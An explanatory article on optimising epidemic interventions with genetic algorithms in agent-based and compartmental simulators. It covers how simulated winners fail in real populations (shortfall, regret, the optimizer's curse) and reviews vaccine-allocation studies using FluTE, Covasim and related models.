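# Optimising Epidemic Interventions in an Agent-Based Simulator with Evolutionary Search: When the Winning Allocation Fails in the Real System

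## Simulator, allocation and the two ways a winner can fail

An epidemic simulator is a computer program that calculates how an infection would spread through a population under stated conditions. Health planners use simulators to decide how to divide scarce resources, such as early vaccine doses, laboratory capacity for tests, or the number of weeks people will tolerate closed schools and restaurants. A planner can try thousands of allocations in the simulator without putting anyone at risk, and keep the one with the best result. The search is usually automated, for instance with a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates from the better earlier ones. The winner is the best allocation for a simulated population. In the real population, it may do worse than the simulator predicted, or worse than another allocation the planner rejected, and either can happen without the other.

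### Two kinds of epidemic model

An agent-based model keeps a record for every simulated person, and the epidemic arises from their contacts. *FluTE, a Publicly Available Stochastic Influenza Epidemic Simulation Model* (Chao, Halloran and colleagues, 2010) simulates metropolitan Seattle, a population of about 560,000. The program creates households of one to seven people in proportions taken from the US census. It then assigns most people to a daytime group, such as a playgroup, an elementary school of about 79 pupils, a high school of about 155, or a work group of about 20. Each simulated day has a daytime and a night-time step. In every step the program takes each infectious person, finds the susceptible people who share a group with that person, and computes a chance of transmission for each pair. This chance depends partly on the contact probability for the setting, which is 0.8 for two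 children in one family and about 0.035 for two pupils at one elementary school. It also depends on how much virus the infected person carries that day and on symptoms, which double infectiousness. The program then draws a random number to decide whether the infection passes.

The simulator represents interventions as changes to these numbers. A vaccine that makes people 40 per cent less susceptible multiplies the chance of transmission by 0.6. In the COVID-19 simulator *Covasim* (Kerr, Stuart and colleagues, 2021), the default chance of transmission per contact per day is about 5 per cent at home, 1 per cent at school or work and 0.5 per cent in the community. A user can close the schools by deleting every school contact.

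A compartmental model drops the individuals and tracks totals. The simplest, the SIR model, divides N people into S susceptible, I infectious and R recovered, and moves them along by differential equations:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of potentially infecting contacts that one case makes per day, and 1/γ is the average length of the infectious period. The product SI is based on the assumption of even mixing, under which every susceptible person is equally likely to meet a case. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gonzalez-Parra, Mahmud and Kadelka, 2024) reviewed 94 modelling studies of who should get scarce vaccine first, most of which used equations of this type. Modellers can relax the assumption by splitting the population into age groups with their own contact rates, but mixing within each group stays even, and the epidemic still runs the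 same course every time. These compartmental models run faster than agent-based ones, so a search can test more allocations. *Deriving effective vaccine allocation strategies for pandemic influenza* (Dalgıç, Özaltın and colleagues, 2017) searched for good allocations in both kinds of model and could test at most 1,000 candidates in the agent-based one and 100,000 in the compartmental one.

Both kinds of model need a measure of how contagious the disease is. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible. An epidemic can take off only if R0 exceeds 1. In the SIR model, R0 is β/γ. An agent-based model has no such formula, so Chao and colleagues measured R0 by infecting one randomly chosen person in a simulated community of 2,000 and counting the people whom that person infected directly. They repeated this 1,000 times for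 each of several levels of transmissibility. Children infected more people than adults did and also caught the disease more often, so the final figure had to be weighted by age group.

### Calibration and replications

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observed or reference data. Kerr and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the differences between simulated and recorded counts, such as cases and deaths. Many combinations of parameter values can produce the same curve, so in a typical calibration they take most values from the literature and let only a few vary. Chao and colleagues tuned FluTE to past influenza pandemics. In the 1957–58 pandemic, about 55 per cent of school-age children and 14 per cent of older adults fell ill; the tuned simulation gave 53 and 23 per cent.

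A close match between a simulator and a past epidemic supports the simulator's account of that epidemic under the measures actually used. It is much weaker evidence about what other measures would have done, which is what a search for allocations relies on the simulator to predict. Chao and colleagues thought FluTE's results were likely to be qualitatively right, but that there were too few data to make it quantitatively accurate across the possible mitigation strategies.

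Agent-based models also produce a different epidemic in each replication, which is a run with its own random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). In one replication the first few cases may recover without infecting anybody, and in another the infection may reach a large school within days. Modellers therefore average results over many replications. Dalgıç and colleagues used 24 replications to score each candidate during the search and 100 for the final comparison. An average of 24 runs still contains some luck, so a search through hundreds of candidates tends to pick one that scored well partly by chance, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

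### Putting a number on an allocation

Write an allocation as a list of numbers, or vector, x = (x_1, …, x_k). In the Seattle study x_i is the fraction of age group i that gets vaccinated, N_i is the size of the group and V is the number of doses. The budget is then

x_1N_1 + x_2N_2 + … + x_5N_5 ≤ V.

A planner with about 169,000 doses, enough for 30 per cent of the city, could vaccinate every child up to the age of 18 and have some 7,500 doses left over.

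A loss function reduces the epidemic that follows an allocation to a single number, where lower is better. The studies in the review by Gonzalez-Parra and colleagues mostly counted deaths (80 of 94) or infections (56), and less often hospital admissions or years of life lost. The choice of loss function can determine which allocation wins, even without modelling error. Of 48 studies that tried to minimise infections or the rate of spread, 41 put younger people first because they have more contacts, while 47 of the 70 that minimised deaths alone put older and vulnerable people and health workers first. Everything below assumes that the loss function has already been chosen.

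Let J_M(x) be the expected loss of allocation x in the model, and J_R(x) its expected loss in the target system, meaning the real population where the planner will use it. The model optimum, x_M, is the allocation with the lowest J_M. Two quantities describe how it can fail:

shortfall = J_R(x_M) − J_M(x_M)

regret = J_R(x_M) − min J_R(x)

Shortfall is what the simulator predicted the chosen allocation would deliver minus what it delivers, so it is negative when the allocation does better than predicted. Regret, which is never negative, is what the best available allocation would have delivered in the same population minus what the chosen one delivers.

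An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose there are three allocations, X, Y and Z, and three populations the planner might be working in.

| | Loss in the model | Real loss, population A | Real loss, population B | Real loss, population C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Y | 12 | 13 | 19 | 8 |
| Z | 15 | 18 | 22 | 15 |
| Shortfall of X | | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Regret of X | | 3 | 0 | 2 |

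The planner picks X because its score of 10 is the lowest in the model. In population A the shortfall is 6 and the regret is 3, because Y would have lost only 13. This is a ranking reversal, since X beats Y in the model but not in reality. In population B the forecast is wrong by the same amount, but X was still the right choice, so the regret is zero. In population C the planner chose badly even though the forecast for X was perfect, so nothing would look wrong afterwards.

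Populations A and B differ in how the model's errors are spread across the allocations. In population B, the model understates the losses by 6, 7 and 7, so the ranking stays the same. In population A, it understates the loss by 6 for X but only 1 for Y, an error of 5 in the comparison. The model had X ahead by 2, so Y is actually better by 3, which is the regret. An error common to every allocation does not change the choice, and a wide margin between the winner and the runner-up means the choice can withstand considerable uneven error. A reversal lower in the ranking, between Y and Z, would cause no regret.

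### The same split in other fields

The same problem arises when software uses price forecasts to decide when a battery should buy and sell electricity. *Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage* (2023) gives a geometric example of two price forecasts with equal error, one of which leads to the same trading plan as the true prices while the other leads to a worse one. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) derives a general link between squared error and regret. The direction that reduces a forecast's regret is the direction that reduces its squared error, after removing the components that cannot alter the decision. For a planner who has to use every dose, overestimating the benefit of a dose by the same amount in every group would be one such component.

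In robotics, *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sim-to-real optimality" for the case in which the policy that is best in simulation is also best in reality. Regret is then zero, and even an inaccurate simulator can achieve this under the right conditions. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) uses an "optimality gap" that corresponds to regret. It also defines a "simulation optimization bias", the average amount by which the best score in a sample of simulated conditions is better than the best performance truly attainable. Shortfall is the sum of regret and a gap like the one this bias averages. In population A, the shortfall of 6 consists of 3 points of regret and 3 points by which the model's best score (10) was lower than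 the best real one (13). In population B, all 6 points come from the gap between the model's best score and the best real one.

Epidemic models offer some evidence that models with bad forecasts can still support good choices. *Essential information* (Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues, 2017) recoded 37 published compartmental models of Ebola and ran them all on the same population of 10,000. Projected outbreaks ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases. The paper then compared five interventions, assuming that each would change its target by 30 per cent. Safer funerals ranked first in 22 models and in the top two in 29; reducing transmission in the community ranked in the top two in 33. The average gain from learning which model was true before choosing an intervention, which amounts to average regret, was 11 per cent of cases. Most of that gain would come from settling the disputes about model structure,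 and very little from settling how large the outbreak would be.

Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, found a similar pattern with 17 models of COVID-19 and four plans for reopening workplaces. Their projections differed widely, but their rankings of the plans mostly agreed. However, both studies show only how far models agree with one another. Models that share a mistaken assumption can agree on the wrong winner, and the regret is 11 per cent only if one of the 37 models is right.

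### The comparison nobody gets to make

Computing regret requires the real loss of the allocations that the planner rejected, but a population goes through a given epidemic only once, under one policy. For example, in November 2020 Kerr and colleagues calibrated Covasim to data from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, and projected three futures to the end of the year: with the restrictions due to start on 16 November, without them, and with them plus much more testing and contact tracing. The restrictions went ahead. Cases stopped rising, as projected, while deaths ran higher than the central projection but inside its 80 per cent interval. We can therefore calculate something like a shortfall for the policy that the county followed. Compared with the restrictions alone, the model also projected about three times as many daily infections without them, and about half as many with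 the extra testing and tracing. No data can confirm either figure, so the county's records cannot show whether it passed up an option with far fewer infections.

A neighbouring county that chose differently is only a rough substitute, because it will also differ in age, housing, behaviour and the state of its outbreak. Even a perfect record of one epidemic is a single replication, while J_R is an average over replications.

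Shortfall is easier to observe but still hard to interpret. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, note that a projection of what would happen under stated conditions can miss because the model is poor or because the conditions never came about. They judged only 31 per cent of their projected scenario-weeks close enough to reality for a fair test of the models. Errors can also cancel. Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, reviewed their February 2021 projections for England and found the median path for hospital admissions a reasonable guide to the scale of what followed. The model omitted the Delta variant and assumed too fast a vaccine roll-out, which lowered the projections. It also assumed too little public caution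 and vaccine protection, which raised them. Such errors might not cancel in the same way under a different allocation.

### What takes the place of the real population

No study appears to have applied an allocation found by a genetic algorithm to a real population and measured the result. All evidence about how these winning allocations fail therefore comes from stand-ins for the target system, and what can be learned depends on the stand-in used.

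The easiest stand-in for the real system is another model. Dalgıç and colleagues took the winning allocations from their compartmental model and compared them in FluTE with those found by searching FluTE itself, so that FluTE stood in for the real Seattle. Every rejected allocation can also be run in the second model, so regret can in principle be computed. In practice, it can only be measured against the best allocation that a search happened to find. With vaccine for 20 or 40 per cent of the population, the compartmental model's allocations led on average to fewer deaths and years of life lost in FluTE than the allocations found by searching FluTE. A more serious problem is that the second model may also be wrong.

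Historical data come from the real system, but they cover only the policy that people followed. Shea and colleagues found 84 US counties of the right size that had kept their stay-at-home orders. The median county recorded 48 deaths, where the combined models had projected 73, within a very wide range. That comparison tests the forecast for staying closed, but not those for the other three plans. Some researchers use a predictor, a model trained on past data, to estimate how the untried policies would have done, but its errors then affect the score.

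Robots allow a more direct test. Muratore and colleagues trained controllers purely in simulation, then ran them on two physical devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and another that balances a pole on a moving cart. An engineer can reset such a machine and try a rival controller from the same starting position, which a health department cannot do with a city. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes earlier work that ran controllers found in simulation on the real robot and used their scores to estimate how well other controllers would transfer. When a simulator imitates the users of a computer system, an experimenter can run a similar test by randomly assigning human participants to rival options and comparing the outcomes, provided that the volunteers resemble the system's eventual users.

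## How genetic algorithms search for an allocation

Suppose a planner sets vaccine coverage for five age groups in steps of 5 percentage points. That gives 21^5, or about four million, combinations before excluding those that exceed the budget. At 24 replications each, checking them all would take almost 100 million simulated epidemics. An agent-based model has no formula that the planner could solve for the best allocation, and methods that follow the slope of a loss function work badly when two runs of the same allocation give different losses.

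A genetic algorithm needs only the scores of candidate allocations. It keeps a population of candidates, builds new ones from those that score best, and repeats this for many rounds, called generations. The winning allocation is the best one the search tried, which may not be the model optimum. Matrajt, Halloran and Longini (2013), in *Optimal Vaccine Allocation for the Early Mitigation of Pandemic Influenza*, note that genetic algorithms do not always converge and that their own solutions may be only nearly optimal.

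### One generation, step by step

An invented town has 200 children, 600 adults and 200 older people, and 300 doses of vaccine. The planner encodes each candidate allocation as a list of three numbers, the doses for each group, and starts with four candidates, A to D.

| | Children | Adults | Older people | People ill in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 0 | 90, 105, 120 | 105 |
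| B | 150 | 0 | 150 | 110, 130, 150 | 130 |
| C | 60 | 180 | 60 | 170, 190, 210 | 190 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 200 | 220, 240, 260 | 240 |
| E (new) | 160 | 20 | 120 | 84, 95, 115 | 98 |
| F (new) | 180 | 120 | 0 | 97, 108, 125 | 110 |

The program runs three replications for each candidate and averages the number of people who fall ill. It selects A and B, which have the lowest averages, as parents and drops C and D.

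Next, the algorithm crosses the parents. E combines A's doses for children with B's doses for the other groups, which gives (200, 0, 150). F is the reverse, (150, 100, 0). The algorithm then applies mutation, a small random change that can introduce a value neither parent had. Here, it changes E's doses for adults from 0 to 25, which gives (200, 25, 150).

Neither list matches the budget of 300 doses any more, since E totals 375 and F only 250. The program repairs each list by multiplying its entries by the factor that brings the total to 300. For E the factor is 0.8, which gives (160, 20, 120), and for F it is 1.2, which gives (180, 120, 0). If scaling pushed an entry above the size of its group, the program would cap it at that size.

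The program scores E and F. The second generation consists of A, B, E and F, from which E and A will be selected as parents. Because A and B stay in the population alongside their offspring, the best score can never get worse. The search stops after a set number of generations, or when the scores no longer improve. E leads A by 7 cases, but runs of A differ by up to 30 cases, so E's lead may be due to luck.

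Real searches vary these steps. Matrajt and colleagues used 50 candidates, 48 generated at random and two made by hand. One of the two distributed the vaccine in proportion to population, and the other did the same among children only. The program carried the best 25 candidates of each generation unchanged into the next, produced 25 more by crossing, and repaired new candidates by scaling, as in the example.

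Shaw, Spears and colleagues (2010), in *Effective Vaccination Policies*, divided vaccine among 12 American cities using an evolution strategy, a close relative of the genetic algorithm. Each generation, the strategy makes 30 offspring from ten parents by mutation alone, then replaces all the parents with the best ten offspring, so a good allocation can be lost. The mutation moves up to 200,000 doses from one city to another, which keeps the total unchanged, so allocations need no repair. Each offspring is scored over ten runs of the simulator, and one that beats the best score so far is scored again over 40 runs. The search stops after 100 generations, or about 30,000 runs, and the winner then gets a final score over 100 runs.

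### Vaccinating by age

Patel, Longini and Halloran (2005), in *Finding optimal vaccination strategies for pandemic influenza using genetic algorithms*, searched for the division of influenza vaccine among five age groups (preschool children, schoolchildren, young adults, middle-aged adults and the old) that would minimise either illnesses or deaths. Their random simulation had 10,000 people and used the age pattern of illness from either the 1957–58 or the 1968–69 pandemic. The vaccine supply was enough for between 10 and 90 per cent of the population.

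Both the genetic algorithm and random-mutation hill climbing found good allocations, but the genetic algorithm was significantly more efficient. Hill climbing keeps a single candidate, changes it at random and accepts the change unless it worsens the score. It can get stuck at an allocation that no small change improves, whereas the genetic algorithm's population of candidates searches in several places at once.

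The best allocations were up to 84 per cent more effective than vaccinating people at random, with the largest gain at middling supplies. This is roughly as expected, since a few doses cannot do much under any plan, and doses for nine people in ten leave few choices about whom to vaccinate. Random vaccination is a weak baseline because it ignores age. The 84 per cent figure also comes from the same simulation that was used to select the best allocation.

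Özaltın, Dalgıç and Erenay (2014), in *Optimal Distribution of the Influenza Vaccine*, count this work among several studies in which vaccinating schoolchildren could reduce illness in the whole population. They study the same question using FluTE, the Seattle simulator, with the economic cost of the epidemic as the loss. Their search, which is not genetic, tries points on a grid around the best allocation so far and makes the grid finer when none is better.

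With an R0 of 1.6 and enough vaccine for 20 per cent of the city, the winning allocation opened vaccination to 95 per cent of schoolchildren, 5 per cent of preschool children and almost nobody else. With an R0 of 1.4 and enough vaccine for 30 per cent, covering 75 per cent of schoolchildren was enough. With an R0 of 2.4, the winning allocation covered nearly all schoolchildren and young adults and three-quarters of preschool children.

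Özaltın and colleagues also compared the optimised allocation with a stronger alternative, a US advisory committee's guidelines for the 2009 swine flu, which prioritised people aged six months to 25 years. In five of the ten settings, the guidelines saved nearly as much money as the optimised allocation. The search therefore gained much less over a sensible expert plan than over giving the vaccine to whoever came first. All these comparisons took place inside FluTE.

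### Dividing doses among cities

Matrajt and colleagues searched for an allocation in a model of 16 Asian cities with 71 million inhabitants, linked by air routes. An allocation has 32 numbers, one for the children and one for the adults of each city. Every day the program draws at random how many infected passengers fly along each route and whether their arrival starts an epidemic. Once an epidemic starts in a city, a compartmental model simulates its spread there.

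In the main scenario the virus has an R0 of 1.5 and starts with ten infectious people in Jakarta. Five million doses, enough for 7 per cent of the population, reduced illness by 85 per cent when people received them on day 5 and by 41 per cent when they received them on day 30. With few doses and an early start, most of the vaccine went to Jakarta. When vaccination started later, the search favoured children in all the cities, and in some cases it found nothing better than the children-only rule of thumb that the researchers had put into the starting population.

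A simplification in the model favoured concentrated plans by ruling out an epidemic in any city where vaccination brought the average number of people infected by each case below 1. A real city could still have a small outbreak, and Matrajt and colleagues warn that their estimates of prevented epidemics may be too optimistic.

They also changed some assumptions, such as spreading vaccination over ten days instead of one, and ran the search again. This measures how well a planner who knew about the new conditions in advance could do. Measuring how well the original winning allocation performs under those conditions would require scoring it again unchanged.

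The American model that Shaw and colleagues used has 55 million people in 12 cities with large airports. To estimate travel between the cities, they counted the non-stop flights that a booking website listed for one Wednesday. An outbreak starts with 100 people in one city, and the search looks for the allocation that leads to the fewest sick days over 450 days.

The winning allocations had a clear pattern. They gave plenty of vaccine to the city where the outbreak began, then favoured small cities with many incoming flights. They tended to stop at about 92 per cent of a city's inhabitants, which in theory is the share needed to halt the virus. Shaw and colleagues turned the pattern into a rule. For each city i they computed

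importance of i = (chance that a flight from the infected city goes to i) / (population of i)

and vaccinated the cities in that order, up to 92 per cent. In the same simulator the rule did about as well as the evolved allocations. It did worse with 5 million doses but better with 15 or 20 million, so at those two supplies the evolutionary search had missed an allocation that people could write down.

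The researchers then compared the rule with real data. They could not try the vaccination plan itself, so they tested whether the importance score predicts where influenza spreads next. For each of the four winters from 2005/06 to 2008/09, they started from states where official maps already showed widespread influenza and predicted the order in which other states would follow. They measured error as the number of swaps between pairs of states needed to make the prediction match the record, which was two, two, one and one. Random orderings needed between 3.2 and 4.2 swaps on average, and did at least as well as the rule 12, 14, 2 and 1 per cent of the time, respectively.

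This is fair evidence that flights and city size help determine where influenza spreads, though it is stronger for the last two winters than for the first two. It doesn't show whether a dose does more good in Las Vegas than in Los Angeles. Testing that would require varying the vaccine supply and comparing the results.

### Coronavirus vaccines in Piedmont and Austria

*An Agent-based Decision Support for a Vaccination Campaign* (Sulis and Terna, 2021) models the Italian region of Piedmont in NetLogo, a program for building agent-based models, with one agent for every 1,000 inhabitants. The genetic algorithm, limited to 300 runs, chose what share of each of seven groups to vaccinate first. The groups included nursing-home residents and staff, teachers, ordinary workers and the young. In the main scenario, vaccinated people could still pass on the virus.

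Without a vaccine, the simulated region had about 325,000 infections. An unoptimised campaign reduced them to about 215,000 according to the paper's text, or 236,000 according to its table. The genetic algorithm's plan, which initially concentrated on workers and other adults who move around a lot, reduced them to 200,000.

About 197,000 of those infections came before the first vaccinations took effect, which leaves 3,000, or three agents at this scale, for the rest of the simulation. A result this small could easily change in another run. The model is also volatile, and Sulis and Terna note that rare chains of contagion can produce very different epidemics. They average 10,000 runs for ordinary comparisons, but the search used cases they had picked as representative. They left for future work the task of repeating the winning plan while randomly varying who gets the vaccine. They did not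 test the plan in any other model or in Piedmont.

The Austrian study came closer to actual decisions, although its search was not genetic. *An iterative algorithm for optimizing COVID-19 vaccination strategies considering unknown supply* (Bicher, Rippinger and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent-based model with one simulated person for each inhabitant of Austria. Workshops with clinicians and officials produced five target groups: people aged 15–44, 45–64, and 65 and over, people with risky medical conditions, and health workers. The planners did not know how much vaccine would arrive, so the researchers built the plan one batch at a time.

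The program first tried giving a batch of 250,000 doses to each group in turn, ran the model ten times for each option, and kept the one that led to the fewest deaths over six months. It then fixed that choice and repeated the procedure for three further batches of 750,000. This took 20 simulated plans instead of the 5^4 = 625 needed for a full comparison. The program chose people aged 65 and over until no one in that group was left to receive a dose, then people with high-risk conditions.

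A stepwise search makes sensible use of the doses already given even if deliveries stop after the second batch, but it can miss a plan that works only when complete. Bicher and colleagues give the example of vaccinating everyone between 16 and 55. With a vaccine that blocks transmission, this might stop the epidemic and so protect the old, but with half the doses it would fail and leave them exposed. A genetic algorithm scores whole plans, so it could find such an allocation even though the planner may never receive all the vaccine.

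The researchers used their results to advise Austria's vaccination planners in autumn 2020, and they say the study played a key role in preparing the planners. They report that by mid-2021 the campaign was beginning to reduce cases and, more clearly, hospital admissions and deaths. But they do not compare the doses people received with the recommended order, or the outcome with that of a different order, so the paper does not show how closely officials followed the advice or what it achieved.

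Bicher and colleagues cite similar recommendations from the World Health Organization and the American and European disease-control agencies as support for their findings. This agreement is weak evidence for the simulator, since most models that count deaths put older and vulnerable people first.

### Policies that respond to the epidemic

The searches described so far fix an allocation in advance. Other methods look for a policy, a rule for choosing the next measures based on the current state of the epidemic. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

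In *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) optimised interventions in the Covasim simulator. They calibrated it to cumulative UK cases and deaths from January to May 2020, using 10,000 agents to represent 67.9 million people. Each simulated week, the policy sets the strength of lockdown (up to half the population), testing and contact tracing. The reward decreases as infections, severe cases, deaths and economic costs increase.

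The best policy imposed a strict lockdown with heavy testing and tracing as soon as the simulated authorities detected the outbreak, then relaxed the measures and later briefly tightened them. It ended with about 300,000 infections and an economic loss of 10 per cent. Alternating seven days of normal life with seven days of lockdown led to about a million infections and a loss of 38 per cent. A simulation of Britain's actual response ended with 2.9 million infections and a loss of 37 per cent.

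Much of the learned policy's advantage over the British record comes from timing. Under the policy, the epidemic was shrinking by the end of February, a month earlier than under the real measures. The policy also received weekly counts of exposed and infectious people in the simulation, which a health department can only estimate. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the policy only in Covasim.

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulator with a world model trained on epidemic data from US states. A world model is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. A large language model proposes measures, and the world model predicts their effects.

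For comparison, Memon and colleagues re-ran ADIOS, an evolutionary method that uses grammar-guided genetic programming. This works like a genetic algorithm, except that each candidate is a tree of instructions instead of a list of numbers, and a formal grammar determines which trees are valid. ADIOS originally evolved its interventions in an agent-based simulator, but the researchers had it search their world model instead, with 50 candidates over 50 generations. It selected parents by tournament, drawing a few candidates at random and taking the best.

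One set of tests used synthetic COVID-19 epidemics from a compartmental simulator. This allowed a cross-model test, which scores a policy in a different model from the one used to select it. In the world model, the ADIOS policy reduced hospital admissions over eight weeks by 12.5 per cent relative to a reference policy, compared with 22.0 per cent for the full language-model system. In the original simulator, the reductions were 12.1 and 25.5 per cent. The ADIOS reduction was therefore only 0.4 percentage points smaller in the original simulator, and all six methods in the comparison kept their ranks.

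The test favoured the world model, which had learned from data that the same simulator produced. The result therefore does not guarantee that the model's predictions will hold in a real population. For the real Omicron wave in the United States, the world model predicted a 33 per cent reduction from the ADIOS policy, but Memon and colleagues had no original simulator in which to check that prediction.

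### Where each winner was tested

The ADIOS re-run is the only evolutionary search above whose winning allocation was scored in a second model. Dalgıç and colleagues also moved allocations from one model to another, but they found them with the same kind of grid search as Özaltın and colleagues.

| Study | Search method | What the winner competed with | Test outside the model that selected it |
|---|---|---|---|
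| Patel and colleagues | Genetic algorithm | Random vaccination | None reported |
| Matrajt and colleagues | Genetic algorithm | Proportional and children-only plans | None |
| Shaw and colleagues | Evolution strategy | Simple rules based on city size | None for the allocation; influenza records for the importance score |
| Sulis and Terna | Genetic algorithm | No vaccine and an unoptimised campaign | None |
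| Özaltın and colleagues | Grid search | US guidelines, first come first served, no vaccine | None |
| Bicher and colleagues | Stepwise search | Other groups for each batch | None; officials received the advice |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Seven-day lockdown cycle and simulated UK measures | None |
| Memon and colleagues (ADIOS re-run) | Genetic programming | Reinforcement learning and language-model policies | The simulator that generated the training data, for synthetic COVID-19 only |

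## Winners picked by random variation between runs

Suppose that a simulator is perfect, so that J_M(x) equals J_R(x) for every allocation x. The planner still has to estimate J_M(x), because it is an average over every epidemic the simulator could produce. The estimate, Ĵ(x), is the average loss over a limited number of replications. For any one allocation it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated tries. But a search picks the allocation with the lowest estimate, which can be low because the allocation is good or because its runs were lucky. The winner's estimated loss is therefore lower than its true loss on average, even though the program computed the estimate correctly.

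Call the winner x̂. The planner's forecast is Ĵ(x̂), so in this section the shortfall is J_R(x̂) − Ĵ(x̂).

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They had in mind analysts who rank projects by estimated value, but the argument works equally well for losses. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof. Let x* be the allocation that is truly best. Then

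J_R(x̂) − Ĵ(x̂) ≥ J_R(x*) − Ĵ(x̂) ≥ J_R(x*) − Ĵ(x*)

The first step holds because no allocation has a lower true loss than x*, and the second because no allocation has a lower estimate than x̂. The right-hand side averages zero because x* does not depend on the runs and its estimate is unbiased. The average shortfall is therefore at least zero, and it is positive whenever random variation between runs could change which allocation has the lowest estimate.

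Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect its true value to fall 0.85 standard deviations short of the estimate. The expected shortfall is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000, so the shortfall keeps growing, but more slowly.

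Equal options are the worst case, because a clearly better option tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, but the figure they printed was wrong. Their 2007 *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* traces the mistake to an error in their simulation model.

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of choosing the best option |
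|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment still falls as the gap widens, but much more slowly than the original paper indicated. At a gap of one standard deviation, disappointment is more than twice the printed figure.

### A thousand equally good allocations

Genetic algorithms compare far more than three options. At the rate used by Matrajt and colleagues, a search would reach 1,000 candidates after 39 generations.

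A search might compare 1,000 allocations that are all equally good. Under each of them the attack rate, the share of the population that catches the disease, averages 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs. If the program scores each allocation by its average over 16 runs, the standard error of a score is 4/√16 = 1 point. The lowest of 1,000 such scores lies about 3.24 standard errors below the true average, so the apparent winner scores about 16.8 per cent, but a planner who adopts it will still get 20 per cent on average.

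With 100 runs per allocation, the standard error drops to 0.4 points and the winner's forecast is about 18.7 per cent, still 1.3 points too low. This takes 100,000 simulated epidemics instead of 16,000. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting the shortfall to a tenth requires a hundred times as many runs.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the scores share part of their error, for instance because every allocation faced the same unusually mild simulated outbreaks, that part shifts all the scores together and gives no allocation an advantage. If the errors have a correlation of ρ between every pair of allocations, the expected shortfall is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the winner in the 16-run case scores about 18.4 per cent instead of 16.8.

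The example also assumes that the runs follow a bell curve, which epidemics often don't. Libin, Verstraeten and colleagues tested vaccine allocations in FluTE, the Seattle simulator, in *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017). With an R0 of 1.4, the outcomes fell into two clusters, outbreaks that died out early and full epidemics. A few early extinctions can make an allocation look excellent. Suppose that one run in ten dies out with almost no infections and the rest infect 20 per cent of the population, for a true average of 18 per cent. Among 1,000 equally good allocations with 16 runs each, the luckiest will typically have six runs that die out, which lowers its observed average to 12.5 per cent.

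Libin and colleagues discard runs in which the epidemic dies out, arguing that planners only act against an established epidemic. This removes a large source of noise, but an allocation then doesn't score higher for making an outbreak more likely to die out.

### When noise also picks the wrong allocation

In the 1,000-allocation example, the planner faces a shortfall of 3.2 points between the predicted and real outcomes, but the regret is zero because every alternative would also have led to 20 per cent. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on a statistics blog, also distinguishes the over-optimistic estimate, which is the curse, from the decision, which may have been the best one available.

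Suppose instead that one of the 1,000 allocations has a true attack rate of 18 per cent. With 16 runs each, it will usually score between 17 and 19, while the lowest score among the other 999 will be about 16.8. The better allocation therefore wins only about 12 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the planner has a regret of 2 points and a forecast about 3 points too low. With 100 runs each, the better allocation wins about 95 per cent of the time. Among equally good allocations, the extra runs would only have improved the forecast, but here they also make the planner much more likely to choose the best allocation.

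This kind of regret may explain why, in the Seattle study by Dalgıç and colleagues, allocations chosen using FluTE sometimes performed worse in FluTE than those chosen using the compartmental model. Model error cannot be the reason, because FluTE was both the simulator and the stand-in for the real city. However, the search in FluTE could test far fewer candidates, which may also explain the result, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of noise in the scores.

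### How a genetic algorithm preserves lucky scores

An elitist genetic algorithm carries its best candidates over unchanged. In the invented town with 300 doses, suppose that E's lead over A was luck and that both would average 105 cases over many runs. If the program stores E's score of 98 and never rechecks it, a later allocation that averages 100 cases but scores 101 will rank behind E. The program will also keep selecting E as a parent, so E's doses for each group will spread through the population of candidates although they have no advantage.

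*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes the same problem in MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that robotics researchers use to collect many different ways of doing a task. MAP-Elites sorts solutions into cells by behaviour and keeps the best-scoring one in each cell, so a solution with a lucky score stays until another in its cell beats that score. In noisy tasks, the final collection can consist mostly of lucky solutions that perform worse than their scores. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) calls such collections "illusory".

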